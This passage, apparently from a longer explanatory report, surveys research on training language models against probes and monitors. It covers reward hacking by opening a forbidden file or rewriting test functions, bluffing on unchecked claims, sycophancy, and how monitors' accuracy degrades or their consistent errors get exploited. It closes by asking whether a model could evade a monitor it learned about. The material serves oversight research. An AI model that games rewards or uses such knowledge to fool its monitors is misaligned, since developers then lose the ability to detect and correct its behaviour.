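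Here τ is an attempt, π(τ) is the probability that the model produces it, E is the average over attempts, and ∇ is the gradient, or rate of change with respect to each weight. The term with π(τ) changes which attempts the model tends to produce. The term E[∇s(τ)] changes the activations that accompany an attempt, even if its wording stays the same. A developer can remove this term by having the program treat the score as a fixed number, which is called detaching it.

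The probe from the earlier worked example, with v = (3, −1) and b = −6, shows how the direct route can make a monitor unreliable. A deceptive text with the activation (5, 0) scores 9. If training could move the activation itself, the quickest way to lower the score would be to move it directly against v. Subtracting 0.2v gives (4.4, 0.2), which scores 7. After four such steps, the activation is (2.6, 0.8) and the score is 1, below the strict threshold of 1.5, although the text is as deceptive as before. Real training changes weights, which affect many activations at once, and the task reward also influences them. But the direct route still pushes activations along the direction the probe reads.

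Detaching the score doesn't fully protect the probe. Training still changes the model's weights, and therefore its activations. If a change happens to lower the score of cheating attempts, training will reinforce it because it reduces the penalty.

A developer can go further and compute the score with a *frozen reference copy*, a model whose weights stay fixed. The program passes each finished attempt to the frozen copy and reads the copy's activations. Changes inside the model being trained then cannot alter the score of a given text, so the model can lower its score only by writing something different. This method requires an extra pass through the copy for every attempt, and the reward no longer includes a probe on the trained model's own activations.

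### Goodfire's experiment with a forbidden file

Fel, Kowal and their colleagues at Goodfire compared these three arrangements in an experiment published in November 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model read its numbers from one file and was supposed to work out the target from a range in the prompt. They instructed the model not to open another file, which contained the target.

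A correct solution on the nth attempt earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, so success earned 1 on the first attempt and 0.84 on the fifth. Failure earned nothing. The model could earn the maximum by opening the forbidden file, or honestly by trying the lowest number in the range first. That number was always the target, but the prompt did not include this information.

The researchers built two kinds of probe for layer 19. They trained a logistic probe (a linear probe that predicts which of two classes an activation belongs to) on the original model's activations as it began permitted or prohibited actions. They built the other kind using difference-in-means on synthetic programming examples, some with honest solutions and some with hacks. An attempt's score was the highest value the probe gave any of its tokens, relative to 31 other attempts at the same puzzle. They subtracted this score from the reward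 with a weight of λ = 0.4, and ran each version of the experiment three times.

With ordinary training and no penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalties based on the probe nearly eliminated this peeking within about ten updates in all three arrangements, and honest solutions rose to between 96% and 98%. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference, so the probe's effect came from what it detected. Discarding the attempts that peeked worked in only one of three runs.

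The benefit carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on, where a forbidden file held the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of attempts. Ordinary training on Countdown raised that rate to 99%, while training with any of the probe penalties lowered it to at most 0.4%. Honest solutions were most common, at 71%, when a frozen model computed the scores.

To compare the three arrangements, the researchers ran a fixed set of the original model's attempts through each trained model and applied the original probe to the new activations. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of prohibited actions the probe identifies and the share of permitted actions it correctly passes, so guessing would score 0.5. When gradients had passed through the probe's score, balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. In the other two arrangements,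 it was still between 0.87 and 0.90. A new linear probe fitted to each trained model scored between 0.97 and 0.98.

Because the texts were the same throughout, the fall to 0.57 must have come from changes in the activations. The activations still differed between permitted and prohibited actions, but the old probe largely failed to detect the difference. The model hadn't evaded the monitor in the strict sense, since it had also stopped opening the file. But if the behaviour later returned in a new setting, a developer still relying on the old probe could miss it.

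Fel and colleagues are inconsistent about which model computed the frozen scores. Their description of the set-up names Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model, but later passages refer to a frozen copy of the original. Training could not change the scorer in either case, but a larger model may judge attempts better, which could account for some of the frozen scorer's advantage on chess. The task was also favourable because the model could earn the full reward without cheating. Where cheating is the only way to a high reward, the task reward would encourage it while the penalty discouraged it.

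### Goodfire's experiment with harmful answers

Another experiment in the same paper used the probe's score as the whole reward. It trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed, using harmful requests as prompts. A separate term kept the models' answers close to those of a teacher model.

Using a difference-in-means direction on a frozen copy of the model as the reward reduced harmfulness more than an existing method by Libon and colleagues, which passes gradients through a probe and refits the probe after every update. On JailbreakBench, a test of harmful requests, the original models scored 0.70 and 0.71 for harmfulness. The existing method lowered this to 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama, while the frozen-copy reward lowered both to 0.01. However, the models trained with the frozen-copy reward refused between 14% and 20% of safe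 requests, compared with between 2% and 10% under the existing method.

The researchers evaluated the monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. When gradients passed through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the researchers kept the training probe fixed or refitted it during training. When they used the same probe only as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. A newly fitted probe did about as well in both cases.

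A further test gives good evidence that the gradients themselves caused the probe's loss of performance. The researchers started with a method that penalised harmful text without using the monitored activations, then added a penalty with gradients through the original probe. With this single change, the probe's AUROC on Mistral dropped to 0.67, compared with 0.82 without the added penalty. On Llama it dropped to 0.74, compared with 0.84. After 400 updates with gradients through the score, the original probe's AUROC on Mistral fell to 0.30, meaning it usually ranked safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones.

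The frozen copy protected the probe for longer, but it didn't stop the models from exploiting the score. In runs of 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, the original probe still worked well on the models and harmfulness remained at 0.01. But answers to harmful requests had become long moralising monologues or strings of refusal phrases, and the models answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests. A developer who checked only the harmfulness score and the probe would have judged both runs successful. The researchers ran each setting once, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

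### When a penalty alone changes the activations

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) gives reason to doubt what Goodfire's results might suggest, that a developer can safely penalise a model with a probe as long as no gradients pass through it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with its written reasoning switched off, on programming problems. The prompt named the function that would test each solution, and the model could earn full marks by writing its own version of that function. Code that passed earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for compiling. The researchers ran each set-up ten times for 400 steps, and every unmonitored run on their standard problems ended in reward hacking. Unlike several earlier studies, they had not prompted the model to hack or prepared it with examples.

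Their main probe used the activations of the model being trained. Linear probes did not work well enough in early trials. Those that averaged over an answer or used only its last token were too sensitive to the answer's length, which grew during training. Those that scored each token separately were bad at classifying answers several paragraphs long. The researchers therefore borrowed a design from Google DeepMind's work on Gemini, in which a small network processes each token and another component learns how much weight to give each token. This produces one score between 0 and 1 for the whole answer. They fitted such probes at five of the model's 36 layers and chose layer 22, where the probe did best on examples not used for fitting.

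The researchers trained the probe on examples of deception unrelated to these programming problems, since a developer often won't have examples of a hack in advance. Such a probe is weaker than one trained on examples of the hack. At the threshold they chose, it caught about half of the hacks in a test set and raised false alarms on about 10% of the other answers. During training, the model lost 3 points whenever the probe flagged its answer.

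Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models became slightly worse at programming than before training. The researchers separated two causes of the probe's misses by scoring the same answers with the activations of both the original and the trained model. At first, the penalty moved the model towards hacks that the probe would have missed anyway, which made the probe's ordinary errors more common. Later, after hacking had become the model's main behaviour, its activations changed too, and the probe scored the same answers an average of 0.24 lower on the trained model than on the original. The penalty produced these obfuscated activations even though no gradients passed through the score.

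In Wong and colleagues' experiment, the change was mostly local. It was large at layer 22 and smaller at layer 18. Probes at layer 9 showed no change, and those at layers 27 and 35 gave slightly higher scores than before. In Goodfire's harmfulness experiment, where gradients passed through the score, the original probes got worse from about layer 6 onward. A spare probe on another layer would therefore probably have been more useful to Wong and colleagues than to Goodfire.

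### Why the pattern of a monitor's errors matters

To find out how much accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time and erred at random. The 70% and 90% monitors suppressed hacks and preserved the model's programming ability at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

The rewards explain why. A successful hack earns 3.5 points before any penalty. If a monitor catches 90% of hacks at random, each hack earns an average of

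3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

The model solved about 35% of problems honestly at the point when hacking usually took off. Allowing for false alarms on 10% of honest attempts, an honest attempt earned

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25,

so honesty paid better. Suppose instead that the monitor always misses the same recognisable 10% of hacks. A model that settles on those hacks earns 3.5 every time, and the monitor's overall accuracy no longer protects it.

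Training found these monitors' consistent errors by trial, from the rewards, without any description of how the monitors worked. Keeping the designs secret would therefore not have hidden those errors. Randomness helped because it left no consistent errors to find.

Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the monitor affected the reward. Weak penalties failed to stop hacking. Stronger ones suppressed it better but tended to produce larger changes in the activations, though the correlation between penalty strength and these changes was fairly weak (0.24). At the strongest setting, where the penalty was proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that escaped the penalty without attempting the problem.

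When the researchers discarded the answers that the probe flagged, so that the model learned nothing about the task from them, the activations did not measurably change. But the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed. The researchers recommend that developers who use probes discard flagged answers rather than penalise them, and lower the threshold for flagging so that the probe misses fewer hacks.

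More relevant training data also helped, but not in every run. The researchers fitted a new probe to hacks from three earlier runs, then repeated those runs with the probe used in training. It prevented hacking, and the activations did not shift. In seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the problems, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores fell by an average of 0.32, about as much as with the weaker probe. As in Goodfire's experiment, the model stopped misbehaving while the monitor became less able to detect the behaviour.

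Monitors that read text had similar problems. When a language model judged the answers and set the penalty, its accuracy on hacks fell by 43 percentage points in the three runs the researchers examined. Three other judges, not used in training, lost between 30 and 34 points on the same answers. The judges kept out of training therefore did little better than the one used in it, perhaps because all four shared weaknesses. The researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have prevented this.

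Goodfire found only a moderate loss when it used scores without gradients, whereas Wong and colleagues found an average drop large enough to put many hacks below the threshold. The figures are not directly comparable because the two groups measured different things, but differences between the experiments could also explain a real gap. Goodfire's logistic probe was fitted to the behaviour it had to detect, and it stopped that behaviour within ten updates, after which the model tried to cheat too rarely for training to refine its attempts. Wong and colleagues' probe missed many hacks from the start, so the model kept hacking under a penalty for hundreds of steps. If this explanation is correct, training pressure is more likely to degrade a weak monitor than a strong one.

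### Monitors that only observe

A *reserved monitor* is one whose scores are never used in training. Keeping a monitor out of training removes the pressure to evade it, but the monitor may still stop working because any training changes activations.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example from a model trained with GRPO on a coding reward. A probe fitted before training and left unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during training, while a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so refitting avoided about half of the loss. This makes the decline from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 in Goodfire's Countdown experiment harder to interpret, because some of it might have happened without any penalty.

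A model can also become dishonest while a reserved probe still reads the truth. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied the effect of rewarding a model for claims nobody checks. In their main task, the model received facts and rules and had to decide whether a conclusion followed from them. Claiming that it followed always earned a reward of at least b, even without a proof. Claiming that it didn't follow earned r only if a checker accepted the model's supporting work.

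When the conclusion does not follow, the model can bluff and receive b for certain, or answer honestly and receive r with probability p, its chance of producing acceptable work. Honesty therefore pays better on average when

pr/b > 1.

One model in the study had p = 0.77, so the threshold for r was about 1.3 times b. No run above this threshold ended in general bluffing. Some runs slightly below it also recovered, because training with a real checker raised p before bluffing had taken over.

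Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the model before reinforcement learning, left its score out of the reward, and then applied it to the trained models. In ten runs that ended in bluffing, the probe still distinguished the two kinds of problem with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. The models continued to represent whether the conclusion followed, though they no longer reported it in their answers.

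With its original threshold, however, the same probe misclassified between 55% and 98% of the problems on which the models could bluff. Suppose, for illustration, that before training the probe scores a problem about 3 if its conclusion follows and about −4 if it doesn't, with the threshold at 0. If training moves these scores to 6 and 2, the probe still ranks the problems correctly but puts them all above the threshold. In the runs where the model ended up honest, the original threshold still classified at least 91% of problems correctly.

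Bottman and Oblomkov contrast their use of a probe with Goodfire's, which matters for anyone who runs a reserved monitor. Their probe was under no training pressure and its direction remained good, but an automatic alarm with the old threshold would have missed most of the bluffs. The developer would have needed fresh labelled examples to discover this. Keeping the threshold secret would not have helped, because nobody had tried to keep scores below it.

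### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Some researchers regard training on signals from inside a model as taboo, according to Booth's article in *TIME*. They object that a developer who trains against a monitor may no longer be able to check whether the training worked. A low score could mean that the model no longer behaves badly or that the monitor no longer detects when it does. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Fel and colleagues cite the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues among those who have treated this problem as a reason to avoid such training.

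Fel and colleagues accept that monitors fail in this way but think researchers might learn to control failures they can describe and detect. In their experiments, the failures followed predictable patterns, and another suitable monitor could still find the concept in most cases. They also argue that avoiding such training would not remove the risk. Developers who notice a hack and then adjust the rewards are already indirectly selecting for models whose hacks they don't notice. Ordinary reinforcement learning also does nothing in particular to keep a model's written reasoning legible.

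Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the programming study, also defended research on the subject in a February 2026 post, *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. The two sides disagree less about researching the method than about using it on a model that people will rely on. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, told Booth that the technique could be one of the biggest advances yet in alignment, but only if it scales and developers can overcome the loss of monitorability. Goodfire would benefit commercially if the technique succeeded.

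The experiments support parts of both positions. Without a penalty, the Countdown model cheated every time, so keeping the probe out of training would have preserved a good detector but left the model behaving badly. When Goodfire let gradients flow through the score, the model behaved well but the detector became nearly useless. Detaching the score or using a frozen copy preserved most of the good behaviour and most of the detector's usefulness, which weakens the case for a complete ban. But the programming study found that detaching the score is not always enough, and it reported that no intervention fully prevented reward hacking without reducing performance. A developer who trains on one monitor has good reason to keep another out of training, preferably of a different kind, and to check the model's behaviour independently.

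Whether these findings apply to the largest models is unknown. The language models in Goodfire's experiments had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Wong and colleagues used one with 4 billion. Booth estimates that Goodfire's models are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make them easier to read. Wong and colleagues note that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways during training, and that probes for them may be harder to train. There is little evidence yet for either view. The length of training also matters, because Goodfire's longest runs revealed problems that had not appeared after 50 updates.

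The method also requires a developer to know what to look for. Goodfire's researchers knew which file the model should not open and could label every attempt to open it. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Boston University, told Booth that the technique could be a breakthrough but that its practical value will depend partly on whether the results justify the work of identifying and interpreting a model's internal patterns.

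In another experiment by Wong and colleagues, the known concept was slightly wrong. They rewarded a model for detailed biographies of famous people, and it learned to invent facts. A hallucination probe caught 68% of the examples in its training data, but only about 30% of the facts the model invented as it learned to exploit the reward. Even after they improved how they used the probe, the rate of reward hacking fell by only 9 percentage points.

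## Whether a new monitor can read what the old one no longer reads

The argument for secrecy also depends on defenders being unable to offset the loss when a monitor's design becomes public. But defenders can replace the monitor. If a probe stops detecting deception after the model is trained further, its builder can run the changed model over labelled texts, record the new activations and fit another probe, which takes far less computation than retraining the model. In Goodfire's reward-hacking experiment, this restored almost all the lost accuracy. However, refitting can work only if the activations still carry the information the old probe relied on.

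### Five levels of monitoring

A monitor may fail because it reads the wrong part of the activations, or because the activations no longer contain the information it is meant to detect. To tell these cases apart, Fel and colleagues group monitors into five levels by how much of the original monitor the defender changes.

| Level | What changes | What a failure shows | What a failure leaves open |
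|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reuse the original direction | Nothing | This direction no longer separates the examples | Another direction may separate them |
| 2. Refit a linear probe | The direction | No linear probe fitted to these examples works at this layer | A nonlinear probe may work |
| 3. Refit a nonlinear probe | The direction and the kind of probe | The nonlinear probes tried so far find nothing at this layer | A different probe or another layer may work |
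| 4. Read another layer | The layer as well | The probes find nothing at the layers tried | The model may spread the concept over several layers or tokens |
| 5. Use another model | Everything | The second model cannot detect the concept in the first one's input or output | The first model may still represent the concept |

A defender would normally try the monitors in the table from top to bottom and stop at the first one that works. Only several failures in a row would begin to suggest that the concept is gone from the model's internal state.

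A refit can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. A few hundred examples may be plenty for a linear probe but too few for a nonlinear one, which has many more parameters. Wrong labels harm both. A failure is therefore better evidence about the model if the same kind of probe, fitted to the same amount of data, worked before the model changed.

A new monitor's success also needs careful interpretation, because a powerful probe can detect a concept in the model's activations even if the model never uses that concept. If a second model detects harmful content in the first model's answers, the defender still learns nothing about the first model's activations.

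### Three changes, illustrated with photographs of birds

Goodfire studied the cause of these failures using a harmless concept, the background of a photograph, which the researchers knew for every image. They combined pictures of landbirds and waterbirds with scenes of land or water and trained DINOv2, an open image model, to tell the two types of bird apart. In the 2,066 training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the model could get every answer right from the background alone. In the test images, each bird appeared on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, the model's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%.

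The researchers found the direction for the background by showing the model 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, and averaging the difference between the activations. They penalised the model when its answer depended on that direction. Applying the penalty at the last layer raised accuracy on the worst combination to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how they measured dependence.

In some of these models, a monitor using the original direction could still detect the background, even though the model no longer used the background to classify birds. In other cases the original direction stopped working, and the researchers found three explanations.

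The background can *move to another direction*, as it did when the penalty stayed on the original direction throughout training. A refitted linear probe can follow such a move. The deception probe in the earlier worked example had v = (3, −1) and b = −6, and the average activations were (4, 1) for deceptive texts and (1, 2) for honest ones. Suppose further training moves the deceptive average to (1, 5) and leaves the honest one unchanged. The old probe now gives the deceptive average 3 − 5 − 6 = −8 and the honest average −5, so it scores the deceptive average lower than the honest one. Refitting the probe by subtracting the honest average from the new deceptive average gives the direction (0, 3), with an offset of −10.5. The deceptive average then scores 4.5 and the honest one −4.5.

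The background can also be *erased from the layer*. The researchers kept updating one form of the penalty to follow the background's direction, and under it the average activations for land and water merged within each type of bird. Neither the original direction nor a refitted nonlinear probe could then read the background. These activations came from the last layer, where a small network turns them into an answer. The probe could compute more than that network, so if it found nothing about the background, the classifier presumably had nothing to use either, which would be good news for a defender. Erasure from a middle layer is less reassuring, because later layers may use information that bypassed it, and the defender has to check them separately.

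Finally, the background can *stay in a form that only a nonlinear probe detects*. This happened when the researchers applied LEACE, an existing concept-erasure technique, at layer 9. LEACE makes the average activation for land backgrounds equal to the average for water backgrounds. Afterwards, the original direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe had 0.59, both close to chance. A nonlinear probe at the same layer stayed above 0.98.

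Suppose, for example, that two land images have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two water images have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so difference-in-means gives no direction. Other directions are no more useful. The direction (1, 0), for example, gives scores of 1 and −1 for the land images and the same two scores for the water images. But a nonlinear probe can multiply the two entries of each activation, which gives 1 for both land images and −1 for both water images.

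Later layers of the model can convert information that a linear probe can no longer read back into a form that it can. In the bird experiment, both linear probes recovered within two layers. A defender who suspects that a linear probe has lost access to the information can try a nonlinear probe at the same layer or a linear one slightly later. The loss came from a technique that equalises averages, which are all a linear probe can use. Goodfire's own penalties did not cause it at layer 9, where the original direction kept an AUROC of at least 0.98.

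The researchers also repeatedly erased a concept from a small artificial network during training. By the end, linear probes could recover almost nothing of the concept, but a nonlinear probe still recovered it almost perfectly. The network took longer to develop this nonlinear encoding than to change the concept's direction, so a test after a short training run could miss it.

Fel and colleagues do not claim their list is complete. A model might encode a concept in combinations of several quantities, or distribute it across layers or token positions, and they expect each of these encodings to need a monitor adapted to it.

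### How far a linear refit goes

In most of the experiments on language models, a linear refit was enough. Goodfire's work on *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is one of the clearest cases. The researchers asked a model factual multiple-choice questions, told it that its answer was incorrect, and counted how often it changed its answer. Earlier work had found that the open model OLMo 3 became more sycophantic while training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, even though an automated judge considered fewer than 1% of them sycophantic. Removing suspicious pairs made little difference.

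Goodfire instead penalised the model when its preference between two answers depended on a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, and the model kept the other benefits of the training. The original direction remained useful as a probe, with its AUROC falling only slightly, from 0.981 to 0.931. A newly trained linear probe separated the two classes perfectly at every step.

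Refitting also worked when the old probe had lost much more accuracy. In Goodfire's longest harmfulness run on Mistral with gradients through the score, the old probe ended up ranking safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. Refitted linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. Nonlinear probes added at most 0.04, and they added about as much on a model trained without any penalty. Training had changed where the activations encoded the distinction between harmful and safe answers, but had not made it noticeably harder to read.

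To find out whether an old probe still works, a defender has to test it on labelled activations from the changed model. The defender can't judge this from how far the concept's direction has turned. In another of the Mistral runs, the harmfulness direction turned by about 50 degrees while the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. The probe and the difference between averages serve different purposes, and one can change a lot without much effect on the other.

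Libon and colleagues (2026), who work outside Goodfire, found much the same in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They trained models against probes for harmfulness or dishonesty, then fitted new linear probes from scratch. The new harmfulness probes had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two original models. The new dishonesty probes reached 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.99. The losses were also small when the researchers repeated the test on other data, including a set not used in training or evaluation.

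Refitting did not fix weaknesses present from the start. On MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, a probe had an AUROC of only 0.73 on the original model, and probes refitted after training reached 0.72 and 0.69.

A refitted probe can also detect a harmful concept when the model has done nothing wrong. In one example, a trained model turned a harmful request into a dessert recipe. The refitted probe rated the answer harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". A defender who flags every high-scoring word would therefore get false alarms.

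### When a new threshold is enough

Sometimes a defender can keep the old direction and change only the threshold, as with Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models. The same was true when Libon and colleagues trained a model against a fixed probe. Harmful and harmless answers stayed apart, but both shifted to the side that the probe classified as safe.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that had lost some of their safety training after fine-tuning on a few examples. Across 72 comparisons, an old probe for harmful prompts kept an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995, but with its old threshold its accuracy was at most 60% in 49 of them. Choosing a new threshold requires some labelled examples, but far fewer than training a new probe, because the defender sets one number instead of thousands.

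These AUROCs are limited evidence about safety, because models that had never received safety training separated the same harmful and harmless prompts almost as well, with AUROCs between 0.907 and 0.944. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts scored about 0.84. The damaged models could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but a monitor that detects this distinction is of little use for predicting whether the model will refuse.

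Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, also found that probes' rankings tended to stay accurate when their scores fell, and they think a lower threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy. They trained Gemma 3 1B to reply less toxically to toxic comments, and compared probes held out of training with probes retrained afterwards. When they added a probe's score to the training loss, the held-out probes had an AUROC of about 0.95 and the retrained ones between 0.957 and 0.973.

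Retraining the probes may not always help. In one version of Wehner and Fritz's experiment, a text classifier, rather than a probe, chose which replies the model should prefer. The retrained probes reached an AUROC of only 0.770, worse than the 0.866 of the older, held-out ones. Toxic replies had become rare, at 11% of the total, which may have left too few to learn from. That can't be the whole explanation, because retraining gave 0.926 in a similar run where the rate was 14%. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and describe the results as noisy, so the low figure may partly reflect chance.

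### Refitting as a change of key

Refitting a probe changes the monitor's parameters but not its type. This resembles replacing a cipher's key under Kerckhoffs's principle, although the two methods work for different reasons.

Refitting a probe on the same model and labelled examples produces nearly the same probe, with the same mistakes, whereas a new cipher key is chosen at random. Refitting therefore does little against an outside user who has found a type of request that the probe misses. To stop that user, the builder has to add such requests to the training examples or use a different kind of monitor.

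Refitting the probe helps more when training has changed the activations, because the new probe fits the changed model. It would work equally well if the developer published its parameters the same day, as long as its scores are not used in training.

A defender also needs suitable examples, unlike someone changing a cipher key. Examples of harmfulness may be easy to reuse. Libon and colleagues fitted their probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers and ran the same answers through each changed model to get new activations. The old labels remained correct because instructions for making a weapon are harmful whichever model processes them.

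Labels for deception can go out of date. A false statement is a lie only if the model making it represents it as false, and training can change what a model represents as true. A statement that was a lie before training may be an honest mistake afterwards. The defender then has to work out again which statements are deceptive, without relying on the old probe.

Some work, including *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026), reports evasion that extends to monitors not used in training. In that paper, monitors refitted on the model's ordinary activations were almost perfectly accurate on ordinary text, but they detected only about 15% of evasion cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, up from 4% before refitting. Refitting on confirmed cases of evasion raised detection to almost 99%.

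A high score on ordinary examples can therefore give a defender false confidence in a new monitor. The researchers argue that anyone who could already confirm cases of evasion would not need the monitor. That seems slightly too strong, because a defender who had confirmed a modest number of cases through slow, expensive investigations could fit a probe to them and screen everything else with little compute. But the defender would have to find those cases first, and for some behaviours there may be none to find until harm has occurred.

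### Monitors that fail together

A new monitor is useful against someone who knows the old one's mistakes only if it makes different mistakes. Wehner and Fritz provide some evidence that good probes can differ considerably. They fitted ten toxicity probes, each to a separate set of 500 examples. The average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. At first sight, this suggests that there are many different probes to choose from.

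Two monitors can use very different directions and still give the same scores. Suppose activations have three entries, but the third is always 0. The directions (3, −1, 0) and (3, −1, 10) are about 72 degrees apart, yet both give every activation exactly the same score. Real activations are not this simple, but they also vary much more along some directions than others, so very different directions can still give similar scores. Comparing the cases that each monitor misses is therefore more useful than comparing their directions.

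Suppose a developer has three monitors, each of which misses 20% of deceptive texts. If their failures are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8%. Now suppose that 10% of deceptive texts have some property that makes all three monitors fail. Each monitor still misses 20% overall, so the other 10 percentage points must come from the remaining 90% of texts. Within that 90%, each monitor misses one text in nine. If those failures are independent, the share that all three miss is

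0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101,

or about 10.1%. That is more than twelve times the previous figure, although each monitor on its own is exactly as good as before.

A fourth monitor with the same weakness would barely help, because the monitors together would still miss at least 10% of texts. Reducing the shared weakness would help much more. If it accounted for only 2 points of each monitor's 20% miss rate, the three monitors together would miss about 2.6% of texts.

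Several monitors could realistically fail together. Wong and colleagues' spare judges got worse along with the judge used in training, and Goodfire's fixed probes on many layers also deteriorated together. Three probes on three layers may therefore be little better than one. A linear probe, a nonlinear probe and a language model reading the text probably share fewer weaknesses, but they could still have one in common if their builders fitted or tested them all on the same narrow examples.

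A developer could measure the overlap between monitors by training a test model against one of them and recording how much worse the others become at detecting the monitored behaviour when it still occurs. The developer needs a separate way to know when it occurs, so this works best for behaviour that a simple check can confirm, such as opening a forbidden file. It would remain uncertain whether the result carries over to subtle deception.

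### What a reserved monitor can establish

A developer who trains a model with one monitor can keep another in reserve. If the first raises no alarms after training but the reserved one does, and a person confirms some of them, the developer has caught evasion of the first monitor. If neither raises alarms, either the behaviour is gone or both monitors miss it. The absence of alarms from the reserved monitor is informative only if that monitor still works on the trained model, which the developer has to check with labelled examples.

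*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) uses a simple calculation to explain why it matters whether a developer trains on a test or saves it for the end. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, and any misaligned model that fails would need only a small change to its weights to pass.

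If the developer trains on the test, MacDermott expects a model that passes to have only about a 10% chance of being aligned, because training would mostly turn misaligned models that fail into ones that pass. If the developer instead tries 100 ideas and runs the same test only on the finished models, nothing pushes the models towards passing it. In that case, 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

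A reserved test still depends on what goes into it. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%. Another reader of the post objected that ideas tend to succeed or fail together. If alignment turns out to be hard, perhaps none of them works, and then every pass is a mistake. Each misaligned model in MacDermott's example has a 10% chance of passing, so after 20 independent attempts the chance that at least one has passed is

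1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

A developer who stops at the first model that passes and reports only that one would have a reassuring result 88% of the time, even though no idea worked. The number of earlier failures is therefore part of the evidence, because a long run of them suggests that few of the ideas work and should lower confidence in the eventual pass.

The calculation also assumes that the developer chooses each new idea without regard to earlier results. After a failed test, developers usually adjust the data or the rewards, train again and keep the changes that improved the result. Some of these changes will have reduced the bad behaviour and others will have made the monitor miss it, but the monitor's score does not distinguish between them. Repeated selection therefore brings back training pressure in a weaker form, through the developer's choices instead of the training algorithm.

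Suppose several rounds of adjustment raise the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 40%, while the share of aligned models among those trained stays at 10%. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 36 of the 90 misaligned ones now pass, so a model that passes has only a 20% chance of being aligned. Once 90% of the misaligned models pass, that chance is back to 10%, and passing gives the developer no information about alignment. Some adjustments would also produce more aligned models, so the decline need not be this steep. But the developer would see only a rising pass rate, whether more models were aligned or more misaligned ones were passing.

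MacDermott accepts that developers can overfit their choices to a held-out test, but argues that in ordinary machine learning this causes far less trouble than training on the test directly. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues against sharply dividing signals into those for training and those for checking, because an ordinary training objective already contains many things that correlate with alignment. It still holds that some signals are better kept out of training, and that what developers leave out determines how well they can measure alignment later.

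A developer can keep a reserved monitor useful for longer by consulting it rarely, reporting a pass or fail instead of a detailed score, and keeping the people who adjust the training from seeing which examples it flagged. These precautions restrict only the monitor's results, so the developer could follow all of them and still publish the monitor's design.

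## Whether a model could evade a monitor because it has learned about it

It is uncertain whether a model could use a published description of a monitor, though an outside user can and a training process cannot. The model's training data may include the description, and the model computes the activations that the monitor reads. If a model could use the description to change those activations, publication would weaken the monitor even if no person tried to get past it.

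Deliberate evasion takes more than knowing that such monitors exist, though. The model would have to believe that one is or might be running, have a motive to avoid detection, and control its own activations well enough to change what the monitor reads. It would also have to stay competent at the task, because evading the monitor doesn't help it deceive anyone if the deception itself fails.

Here, "believe" and "motive" mean only that a model represents something, such as the presence of a monitor, and that the representation affects what the model does. They don't imply that the model has or lacks experiences.

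A published paper directly supplies only knowledge of the monitor. It may make a model more likely to believe it is being monitored, but the model can't learn from it whether a probe is running in a particular conversation. The paper also doesn't give the model a motive to evade the probe or control over its internal states. The evidence on these conditions comes from different kinds of research and is much better for some than for others.

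### Recognising a test without mentioning it

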